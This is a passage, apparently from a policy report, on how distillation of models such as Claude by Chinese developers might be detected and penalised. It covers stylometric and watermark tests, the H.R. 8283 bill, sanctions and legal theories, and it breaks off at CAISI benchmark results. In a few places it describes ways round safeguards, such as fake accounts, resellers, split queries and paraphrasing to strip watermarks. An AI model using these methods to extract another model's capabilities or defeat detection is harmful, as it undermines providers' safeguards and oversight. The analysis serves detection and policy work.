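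*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping word sequences did not reliably identify a student model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. The student's grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, followed the teacher's more closely. The researchers chose from a fixed list of candidate teachers, which is easier than determining whether a model had a teacher at all.

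How a model uses software tools may be more revealing, because there are often several correct ways to finish a task. To cancel a flight, every model must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, discarded the steps that every successful model took and compared the optional ones, along with habits such as checking a change after making it. They tested 18 models on 150 customer service tasks and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 82.7% for similarity, close to the 83.0% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. Z.AI's GLM-4.6 scored 80.3%.

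In a controlled distillation experiment, the student model became more similar to its actual teacher and less similar to another model, which suggests that the measure reflects more than general competence. But the differences are small. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79.5%, less than one point below GLM-4.6 and above every DeepSeek and Qwen model in the study.

In the most recent study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models each write about 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models which laboratory's model had written each text, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It also recognized some earlier Chinese models, but almost none of the latest ones.

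| Model that wrote the texts | Fable 5.2 named the right developer | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | Claude |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | Claude |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 89% | – |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0% | GPT |
| MiniMax M3 | 0% | GPT |

Fable 5.2 may name a famous developer when it does not recognize a text. When it answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time. Desai and colleagues therefore checked the result without a language model, by measuring the frequency of the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length. This method also found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model, and that the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were closest to a GPT model. Recent models from several laboratories share a dense style, which could make unrelated models look alike. After the team corrected for this,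 K3's shift toward Claude shrank by about half, but K3 was still closest to a Claude model.

This is the best public evidence from a released model that K3 learned from Claude, and it fits the account logs in which Anthropic traced 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. It does not support the narrower accusation that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model behind only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so the method cannot distinguish Fable's influence from that of the older Opus.

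The Qwen results fit the logs less well. Anthropic attributed far more traffic to Alibaba than to anyone else, yet Qwen3.6 27B still wrote like a Qwen model and Qwen3.8 Max wrote like GPT. Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for code and reasoning, which a test on stories and opinion pieces could miss. Pretraining on newer web pages could also have made all these models write more like popular chatbots, but that would not easily explain why Kimi and GLM moved toward Claude while Qwen and MiniMax moved toward GPT.

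### Shared weights and shared answers

Some tests of a model's "provenance" check whether one model is a modified copy of another, not whose answers it learned from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares two models' outputs through an API and tests whether they agree more often than chance would explain. More than 90% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs. *Stemma* (2026), which is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's study despite the name, counts two models as related only if they are identical or one derives from the other, so models with merely similar training count as unrelated.

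Such a test could catch a company that downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it and sold it as its own, but not one that distilled Claude, because distillation doesn't copy Claude's weights. A negative result on Kimi K3 would therefore be no evidence for or against the American accusations.

Other researchers look for subtler traces of a teacher's answers. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) warns that tests based on behavior produce many false positives, because models trained on similar data behave alike. It instead examines mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and treats the routing patterns as a signature that survives distillation. If the routing isn't visible, the method trains a stand-in model to imitate the suspected student and examines the stand-in's routing. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection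 for Open-weights Models*, use only the student's weights and the teacher's API, which is the access an outsider has to Kimi and Claude. But they tested image models, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to language models.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to remove the effect of the web by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and compute how well the suspect and the earlier model predict each answer. The score for a teacher's answer y to a prompt x is

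f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

where ℓ is the average loss per token (lower is better), S is the suspect and R is the earlier reference model. Suppose the suspect has a loss of 0.60 on R1's solutions and the reference has 0.90, so R1 scores 0.30. On Llama's simpler solutions the losses are 0.40 and 0.45, so Llama scores 0.05. The suspect predicts Llama's text better in absolute terms, but it has moved much further toward R1, which makes R1 the likelier teacher.

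In controlled experiments, the method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 small student models, and for one student it needed only 32 training examples. It also ranked R1 first among ten candidates for seven publicly released models trained on R1's answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed every time. This seriously limits its use for testing whether Claude or GPT was the teacher, since their developers hide the full reasoning.

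Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder than choosing the most likely one. The formal test names a teacher only if the best candidate's lead over the second exceeds a threshold set on known cases. It found the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. The six it missed were among the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not write long reasoning. Rawat and colleagues then removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test wrongly named another model. It never did when the threshold had been set using other students of the same teacher, but it did in 5 of 19 cases when the threshold had been set without any students of that teacher. An examiner of a Chinese model would often be in the second situation.

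The method also depends on a suitable reference model. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Rawat and colleagues had only the much older GPT-2 XL. The method ranked the Chinese models R1 and QwQ as the most likely teachers, a result they call highly uncertain. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they had a better reference, the model's own preview version, and the method ranked R1 as the most likely teacher. If Alibaba did use R1's answers, it probably broke no terms, because DeepSeek's license for R1 allows distillation.

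In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train some "shadow" models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The second group gives a direct estimate of how models behave without distillation. With one type of teacher and one type of student, the test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, meaning that it should wrongly flag about 2% of independent models. But those independent models had not been trained on recent web data containing a lot of AI-generated text, as a real suspect would have been. Training shadow versions of a model as large as Kimi K3 would also cost far too much for most examiners.

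### What a positive result means

Even an accurate test can mislead if few of the models tested are distilled. Suppose an examiner tests ten models, two of which learned from Claude's answers. The test detects 95% of distilled models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the results would be:

| Result | Distilled (2 models) | Not distilled (8 models) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
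| Negative | 0.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

On average, the test flags 2.3 models, 1.9 of them correctly, so a positive result is right 83% of the time. The chance that it flags at least one of the eight models that were not distilled is 34%. If the examiner checks each model against three possible teachers, with a 5% risk of error each time, only about 62% of the flagged models are distilled. If the false-positive rate is 5 in 19, as Rawat and colleagues found for unfamiliar teachers, that share falls to 47%.

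A second test helps only if its errors have different causes from the first test's. A model trained on web pages containing Claude's output may both call itself Claude and write like Claude, so those two results should not count as independent evidence.

### What DeepSeek told *Nature*

In the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples and gave its fullest account of its training data. It said it had trained V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding AI-generated text, though some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI models. It also pointed out that this data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released a preview of o1.

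Outsiders can check parts of DeepSeek's account. Public web archives from before July 2024 contain ChatGPT answers. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, found the account plausible because other groups had also improved models' reasoning with reinforcement learning alone, though he said he could not be completely sure. The reviewers could not verify what was in the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples, because DeepSeek did not publish them.

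American developers' disclosures about their training data are not much more precise. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) collects such statements, including Anthropic's description of Claude's training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, licensed and user-provided material.

Rawat and colleagues found some evidence against DeepSeek's account. In their tests, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers of R1. They also looked for unusual Unicode characters, which o1 uses often and passes on to its students. The signal was 0.94 in R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 in four models they had trained on o1's answers. A signal so far above that of known students suggests that something other than distillation contributed, perhaps the reference model, a small DeepSeek model from January 2024.

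V3-Base would be a closer reference because DeepSeek made R1 from it, and its weights are public. The two models share the same pretraining, so comparing them would largely cancel out whatever V3-Base had learned from the web. Pretrained models sometimes worked badly as references in Rawat and colleagues' experiments, so an examiner should also try the chat version of V3. Even then, o1's hidden reasoning would make a negative result hard to interpret.

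### Marks planted in the teacher's answers

A provider can make detection much easier by marking its model's answers. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half at each position, and the provider makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a student model trained on many such answers picks up a slight preference for green tokens. A model that never saw the marked answers should choose green tokens about half the time.

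*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the student's design in advance. The examiner gives the suspect many pieces of text and has it choose the next token for each. If a fraction g of n tokens is green, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that chance alone would produce so many:

p ≤ exp(−2n(g − ½)²)

If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, the p-value is at most 0.0003. With 1,000 tokens, the bound for the same percentage is 0.45, which is too weak to count as evidence. The examiner can guard against accidental preferences for certain words by repeating the test with hundreds of random keys that the provider never used, and the real key should stand out from them.

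Marking does not make the answers less useful for training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that students trained on marked reasoning did as well on two mathematics tests as a student trained on unmarked reasoning. Antidistillation sampling instead changes the teacher's choice of words so that the answers remain useful to customers but make poor training data. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) proposes a newer version and tests it by training students on the altered answers. Antidistillation protects the teacher but isn't designed to show afterwards who copied it.

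Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that further training often weakens or removes marks, and a developer could also have its own model paraphrase the answers before training on them. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Customers also publish Claude's answers on the web, where other developers collect them. If Anthropic marked every answer with the same key, a Chinese developer's model could test positive simply because the developer had crawled the web.

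### A test that outsiders could believe

The provider could use a separate key for each group of accounts it suspects of distillation. Ordinary customers would never receive those marks, so few answers carrying them should end up on public web pages. Before the suspected developer releases its next model, the provider would give a neutral examiner the keys and a dated record of which accounts received which marks. This would prevent the provider from searching for a favorable key afterwards.

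The examiner would then test the new model, several American models and some older models that cannot have been trained on the marked answers. Ideally, the staff running the tests would not know which key is real. The examiner would publish every result, including negative ones, and its error rate on models with known training data. Both sides would have to accept the examiner, which probably rules out a US government agency.

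If a new Kimi model showed a strong signal for only the key used on Moonshot's suspected accounts, the model probably didn't learn the marked answers from the web. Moonshot could still have bought them from a reseller or data vendor, so the examiner would also need the account logs to show who queried Claude. The test would work only on answers that a provider marked when it generated them, so it cannot settle the argument over R1.

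## Penalties for unauthorized distillation: what was adopted, proposed and disputed

By early December 2026, American officials had repeatedly accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation but had announced no penalty against any of them for it. The measures in force are instructions to American agencies and diplomats.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
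| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee approves H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 | Not law |
| 23 April | White House memo NSTM-4 | Adopted |
| 24 April | State Department warnings to other governments | Reportedly under way since April |
| June | Security memorandum NSPM-11, with provisions on distillation | Adopted |
| June | News that the administration is holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 others | No listing for distillation |
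| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions and Entity List designations | Not carried out |
| October | Bipartisan bill for federal guidance on distillation | Proposed |

### What the administration has done

In NSTM-4, a National Security and Technology Memorandum, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation and made four commitments, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out. The administration will tell American AI companies what it learns about distillation attempts, including the tactics and actors involved. It will also help them coordinate their defenses and develop best practices with them. On penalties, it promises only to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

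The advisory that three security agencies published in September fits the defensive commitments because it describes tactics, names six developers and recommends countermeasures. The accountability commitment had produced no comparable result by early December.

Just Security also cites reports that the State Department told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that it sent Beijing a formal message. American officials need other governments' help because some of the resellers and account networks operate outside China. In June, the security memorandum NSPM-11 added provisions on distillation. Like NSTM-4, it directs American agencies and does not itself penalize foreign companies.

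### Threats and postponed listings

Bessent made his threat in July 2026, a month after news that the administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others to the Entity List. The trade truce with China is a likely reason for the delay. Under the truce, BIS had also suspended its Affiliates Rule until November 2026, as Just Security noted in its earlier article on sanctions. The rule automatically extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The suspension shows a wider reluctance to restrict Chinese companies during the truce, but it doesn't explain why officials held off on listing DeepSeek in particular.

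Two developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation were already on the list for other reasons. BIS listed SenseTime in October 2019 over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military through AI. It added Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November 2026 over suspected chip diversion. The administration was therefore willing to list part of a major Chinese developer's group, but on hardware-related grounds.

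Z.AI's record suggests that the Entity List does little against distillation. Since it was added to the list, the company has gone public, released competitive models and, according to Anthropic, queried Claude millions of times. The list restricts the supply of American goods, software and technology, but an API customer receives answers from a server in another country. Anthropic also already refused to serve Chinese companies.

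A listing would affect DeepSeek or Moonshot mainly by replacing case-by-case review of H200 chip exports with a presumption of denial. But Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and BIS already refuses exports of the stronger Blackwells by default. A listing in December 2026 would therefore have reduced the developers' lawful chip supplies less than one made while Nvidia was still selling H200s. It could still deter suppliers, investors and foreign partners.

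### What H.R. 8283 would do

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April 2026. It would have the government identify foreign distillers, publish their names and consider sanctions. It would not make distillation a crime or give American companies a new right to sue.

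**Definition.** A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

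The third condition does not require deception. A foreign company could open an account under its own name, pay its bills and still commit an "attack" by training a model on the answers. There is also no minimum scale, so even a thousand prompts could count. In effect, an American developer would decide what counts as an attack when it writes its terms of service.

The protected model must be closed and belong to a US person, so training on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b, which the September advisory lists among Moonshot's sources, would not qualify. Buying stored Claude conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, might not qualify either, because the three conditions all describe "such querying" and the buyer of stored conversations does not query the model.

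The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic looks for most of these signs in its logs, and ordinary programming work can produce several of them. Officials could weigh all the evidence together, but they would not need any evidence that an answer entered a training set.

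"Entity of concern" covers companies from China, Russia and any other embargoed countries that the Secretary of State designates, and companies under their control. It also covers any other foreign person that carries out an extraction attack. The same sanctions could therefore apply to DeepSeek and to a start-up in Seoul that trained on Claude's answers, but not to a start-up in California that did so.

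The bill treats resellers separately, as "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts to users whom a model's owner excludes because of their location. The definition covers a transfer station even if its customers only use the model to fix bugs, but excludes services that merely disguise a user's location to support free expression. However, the government would assess only providers that are themselves entities of concern. An independent reseller in Singapore, with no Chinese parent or controller, might avoid assessment unless officials treated it as taking part in the attacks.

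Within 180 days, the Secretary of State and the agencies that oversee export policy would have to determine who had carried out attacks, who had supplied the accounts and whether any government bodies had helped. They would also have to estimate the number of attempts over two years, compare detection methods and assess the economic and security consequences. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would send Congress an unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex, and publish guidance for companies. It would update the report every year for three years.

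Just Security calls the assessment important because the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer, and it expects the report to fill that gap. But the bill does not directly require officials to determine how much a developer's models gained from distillation. The closest requirement is the assessment of consequences, which officials could meet by estimating lost American revenue, without comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers.

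Under the bill, the State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. The department could not reveal a company's confidential information without permission, so the list might name a developer without including the logs that support the accusation. The bill as introduced has no procedure for a developer to contest its entry.

**Entity List vote.** An interagency committee would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add certain attackers, and affiliates with at least 50% common ownership, to the Entity List. The vote would cover only attacks that take place after the government completes its first assessment.

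If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June and the vote by 30 July. If the State Department used all its time, the committee would have to vote on attacks from the preceding 30 days. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 would not require a vote, although BIS could still list those developers under its existing powers. For the public list, the assessment must find attacks "in the past year". If that means the year before 30 June 2027, it would include DeepSeek's traffic from July 2026 but not the MiniMax campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

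**Asset freezes.** The president could freeze any property that comes under American control and belongs to an identified attacker or account provider, including those named in the first assessment. This authority is optional and rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The bill exempts humanitarian trade and authorized intelligence and police work. It does not waive IEEPA's usual requirement that a national emergency be declared, so the president would presumably have to declare one or rely on an existing one. Anyone who willfully broke the sanctions could face up to 20 years in prison.

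### From the committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026. On 28 May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the amended version would cost $35 million through 2031 and that the agencies would need the equivalent of five more full-time employees. According to the office, the amended version would also require the Commerce Department to share threat information with American model owners. The original text provided only for owners to share information with the department.

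The analysts expected more refusals of export licenses but thought "very few additional people and entities" would be affected. That may be right if the president seldom uses the sanctions. Many more would be affected if he froze the assets of Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and whose models American companies use.

In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moves the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. That would put more of the work in the department that runs the Entity List. The amendment keeps the definition of an attack and the limit on which attacks require a vote.

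December press accounts of the negotiated defense bill name three export control measures, but not H.R. 8283. The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Neither chamber had held its final vote when the text came out on 8 December.

A smaller bipartisan bill from October 2026 would provide guidance instead of penalties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, advise companies on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that the attacks reward stealing over innovation.

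### Why existing law fits badly

American companies already have several legal theories available, and each covers part of what they complain about.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so a breach of contract is often easy to describe, but the right defendant is harder to find. If Moonshot used a transfer station, which resells access to models, the reseller or the owner of a stolen account accepted the terms, and Moonshot may never have done so. Damages are also hard to prove because the distiller usually paid for its tokens, so the provider would have to show what it lost when a rival model improved. A breach of contract is not a crime, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments.

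Copyright law may even block a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp.'s suit against the data company Bright Data for collecting public posts. He held that federal copyright law prevented X from using its terms of service to control copying of material it did not own. A model provider has a better case, since it generates the answers for a paying customer, but a distiller could still argue that copyright law bars the claim.

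The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorized access by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains on Claude's answers therefore probably does not violate the act, even if the terms of service forbid such training.

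The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a better fit for false identities and repeated evasion of bans. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had violated the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its connections. Alibaba's alleged move to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first looks similar. Just Security describes the act as potentially a more direct fit than trade secret law. However, the offense would be the unauthorized access rather than the distillation, so a programmer who evaded a ban just to fix bugs could also commit it.

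American trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people, so a single answer is hardly secret. The law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a lawfully obtained product functions, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

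A provider could argue that its model's answers become a trade secret when collected in bulk. In a 2020 dispute over life insurance quotes, a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect a huge number of publicly available quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. But Claude has no comparable database of finished answers, and a student model's parameters are not a copy of Claude's. The hidden chain of thought is a stronger candidate for a trade secret, because OpenAI and Google withhold it. Whether outputs qualify is unsettled, so Just Security would not begin with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorizes sanctions for trade secret theft.

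American copyright law requires a work to have a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it refused copyright for a picture that its owner said a machine had made on its own. Most raw answers from Claude or GPT therefore have no copyright for a distiller to infringe. Providers also generally assign whatever rights they have in the answers to the customer, which leaves them with little to assert against someone who copies those answers.

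Anthropic could therefore have a good case about the fake accounts but a weak one about how the answers were later used. H.R. 8283 would avoid this problem by treating the breach of terms as a national security matter. The government would not have to show that anyone stole property or prove its case to a jury.

### Sanctions in stages

The most detailed proposal for penalties, published in Just Security, argues that American companies can block accounts but cannot change Chinese developers' incentives, because distillation costs them little and goes unpunished. Under the proposal, pressure would increase in three phases, and each developer would be told how to end it.

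BIS would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The listing would not cover rented computing power, and the risk intelligence company Kharon has found that Chinese companies created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

In the next phase, the president would declare a national emergency over the misuse of American AI capabilities. American cloud companies would have to stop selling the listed developers computing power for training, and the Treasury could freeze the assets of individual executives, researchers, engineers and account resellers. The government would also add the developers to two other lists, both of military-linked companies, one restricting American investment and the other Pentagon procurement. If the developers still did not change course, the president would freeze their assets too and threaten foreign cloud companies that continued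 to serve them.

The gradual approach leaves room to negotiate. Just Security praises H.R. 8283 for the same reason, because its sanctions are optional and a president can postpone them or trade them for a change in conduct. But developers may conclude that officials will postpone penalties for unrelated reasons, such as a trade truce, and the held-back listings give them some grounds to think so. A mandatory penalty would be more credible but harder to use in negotiations.

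Just Security calls for "verifiable commitments" but does not explain how to verify them. A promise to stop unauthorized distillation would be difficult to verify, because a drop in suspicious traffic could mean that a developer had become better at disguising it. An inspector would need access to the developer's training data.

China could also retaliate. American laboratories sell little there, so according to the proposal, Beijing would probably restrict mineral exports instead. The United States has no significant capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which are needed for magnets and many weapons, and has little in reserve for a long cutoff. Retaliation could therefore hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

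### Chip controls first, or a narrower bill

A Lawfare analysis recommends putting chip controls before sanctions for distillation. Chips are easier to control than text because a few companies make them and each has a serial number. A developer also needs chips to turn a teacher model's answers into a better model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly asks the White House to add policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. It also calls for specific accountability mechanisms, which NSTM-4 lacks.

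FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, argues instead that China gets around chip controls by distilling closed American models rather than training its own. The training experiments partly support both sides. Fine-tuning a small model on a teacher's answers takes too little computing power for chip controls to prevent, but the best Chinese models also depend on pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, which need far more computing power.

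Congress moved faster on chips. The defense bill text of December 2026 would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. These provisions would affect a developer whether or not it had used distillation, so the government would not need to prove how a model was trained.

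Others accept the aim of H.R. 8283 but want to change the text. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, calls the bill "a strong starting point" in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026). It asks for targeted changes so that the law stops large-scale theft without discouraging legitimate research or slowing American innovation. IAPS also wants amendments, including some on cooperation with industry.

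Deleting the condition that covers a mere breach of terms would narrow the bill. The government would then have to show evasion or false credentials, which is close to Fedasiuk's proposal to punish the fraud rather than the training method. But an honest foreign customer could train on millions of Claude's answers and face only a contract claim. A minimum number of queries would protect small research projects, though supporters of the current text could object that it would encourage developers to split their queries among many companies, much as they might split rentals to stay below the BIS chip threshold.

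### Research, open models and the Chinese view

Nathan Lambert and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) urge restraint to protect research and open models. Researchers often query models thousands of times to test their safety, compare their skills or build training sets, and this traffic can look like a distillation campaign. The bill excludes training that complies with the model owner's terms, but that helps researchers only if the owner permits their work.

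The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers foreign researchers in America. It applies to any "foreign person", meaning someone who is not a US person, but does not define a US person. Sanctions rules usually count anyone physically in the United States as a US person, while export rules generally treat visa holders as foreign. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston who fine-tuned a small model on Claude's answers might therefore count as a potential attacker. The government would be unlikely to sanction such a student, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project.

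Supporters can reply that H.R. 8283 expressly calls authorized training a legitimate research method, and that officials would have little reason to pursue an academic experiment. That is a reasonable prediction about today's officials, but it protects researchers less than a written exemption would. The reply also doesn't address open models. American researchers, including Lambert's own team, use Chinese open-weight models as teachers. Full sanctions on those models' developers could make that work legally risky, even though the researchers never used a closed American model.

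Some Chinese scholars believe the real aim is to protect an American lead. The text of H.R. 8283 partly supports this view, since it cites American "economic competitiveness" alongside security, protects only American-owned models and applies only to foreign distillers. The bill would not cover an American company that distilled a closed Chinese model against its terms.

American supporters openly acknowledge this aim and regard the lead as a security interest in itself, because the Chinese military buys systems built on DeepSeek's models. Just Security adds that American companies accused of misusing other people's work can be sued in American courts, while Chinese developers are largely beyond those courts' reach. The Chinese argument is therefore strongest against the claim that Washington is enforcing a neutral rule. It is a weaker defense of fake accounts, which would break the providers'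 terms whatever Washington's motive.

### Costs for American companies

Many American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. An Entity List designation would not by itself ban these models, but it could cause problems if an American engineer sent export-controlled software or technical help to Moonshot while adapting its Kimi model.

An asset freeze would go much further. Just Security warns that it would affect payments, hosting and licenses, and would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on these models. For example, if an American business downloaded Qwen in 2025 under a permissive license and runs it on its own computers, it pays Alibaba nothing and sends it no data, so there may be no continuing transaction to block. If the business buys support from Alibaba, the sanctions clearly cover the payment. A new download after the freeze falls between these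 two cases, because Alibaba still owns rights in the model.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", a term that includes publications, films and artworks. A company could argue that published model weights also count. No court has decided this, and the government could answer that weights work more like software than a book. The Treasury could remove most of the doubt by issuing a general license, a public permission that would let Americans keep using models they had already downloaded.

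Cloud companies host Chinese models for American customers, sell computing power abroad and sometimes resell Claude or GPT. If a developer were put on the Entity List, these companies would have to add screening for customers linked to it or its affiliates. Sanctions would also require them to block property and report it, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake, such as a careful company's failure to spot a disguised customer.

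Industry groups have objected to these burdens. Just Security considers their concerns legitimate but still supports using the sanctions, with licenses and periods for winding down contracts to address those concerns. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cost to private companies would be well below $214 million a year. That estimate assumes the bill would affect few people and companies, which might not hold if it affected a large cloud provider or a widely used model.

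### Sharing data with competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could detect more distillation campaigns if they compared data on suspicious accounts. A network of accounts that Anthropic has banned may move to Gemini the next day, and each company sees only the activity on its own services. They exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but antitrust law makes them cautious because competitors that discuss which customers to refuse can look like a cartel.

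Just Security expects courts would accept a narrow exchange of security data, such as the technical signatures of a fake account network. But courts would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition in each case, and the uncertain outcome is enough to make company lawyers hesitate. The author's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement. In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, the two agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate information sharing. Congress made that position a legal protection in 2015, in a law due to expire on 30 September 2026.

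H.R. 8283 as introduced would let companies send information to the Commerce Department in confidence. It would not protect them when they share information with each other, although NSTM-4 commits the administration to helping with such sharing. Any protection would need to cover signatures of fraudulent traffic, which serve security, but not prices, product plans or lists of ordinary customers, which could help three powerful companies divide a market. A blocked customer would also need a way to correct a mistake, because it could lose access to all three providers after a false accusation from one.

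### Safety talks

Penalties could make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to discuss the risks of AI. If BIS listed DeepSeek, an American expert might need a license to give its engineers controlled technical information, even about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Ordinary conversation and published research would remain lawful, but many companies would avoid such discussions.

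After BIS listed the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, American engineers became unsure what they could say in international standards bodies where Huawei took part, and BIS later wrote an exception for that work. Just Security proposes a similar, narrow exception for AI safety and risk dialogues if BIS lists DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. If the Treasury froze the companies' assets, the dialogues would need separate permission from the Treasury, because it is not bound by exceptions in BIS rules.

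Neither exception would oblige Beijing to continue the safety dialogue. It could suspend the talks in response to sanctions, or refuse to continue them without relief from sanctions. American negotiators would then have to decide whether to ease penalties for distillation in exchange for cooperation on safety. Officials who want to use sanctions as bargaining leverage might welcome that choice. But the talks also benefit the United States, and each side might hesitate to report a dangerous failure in its own models if the other could use the information to justify new restrictions.

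## Performance tests and release dates: are the measures working

If chip controls and defenses against distillation hold Chinese developers back, their models should be weaker or come out later than they otherwise would. Test scores and release dates could show such an effect, but nobody knows how good a Kimi or GLM model would have been without the American measures.

### The government's tests

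The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the center's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

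That November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. The percentage scores below come from CAISI (2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

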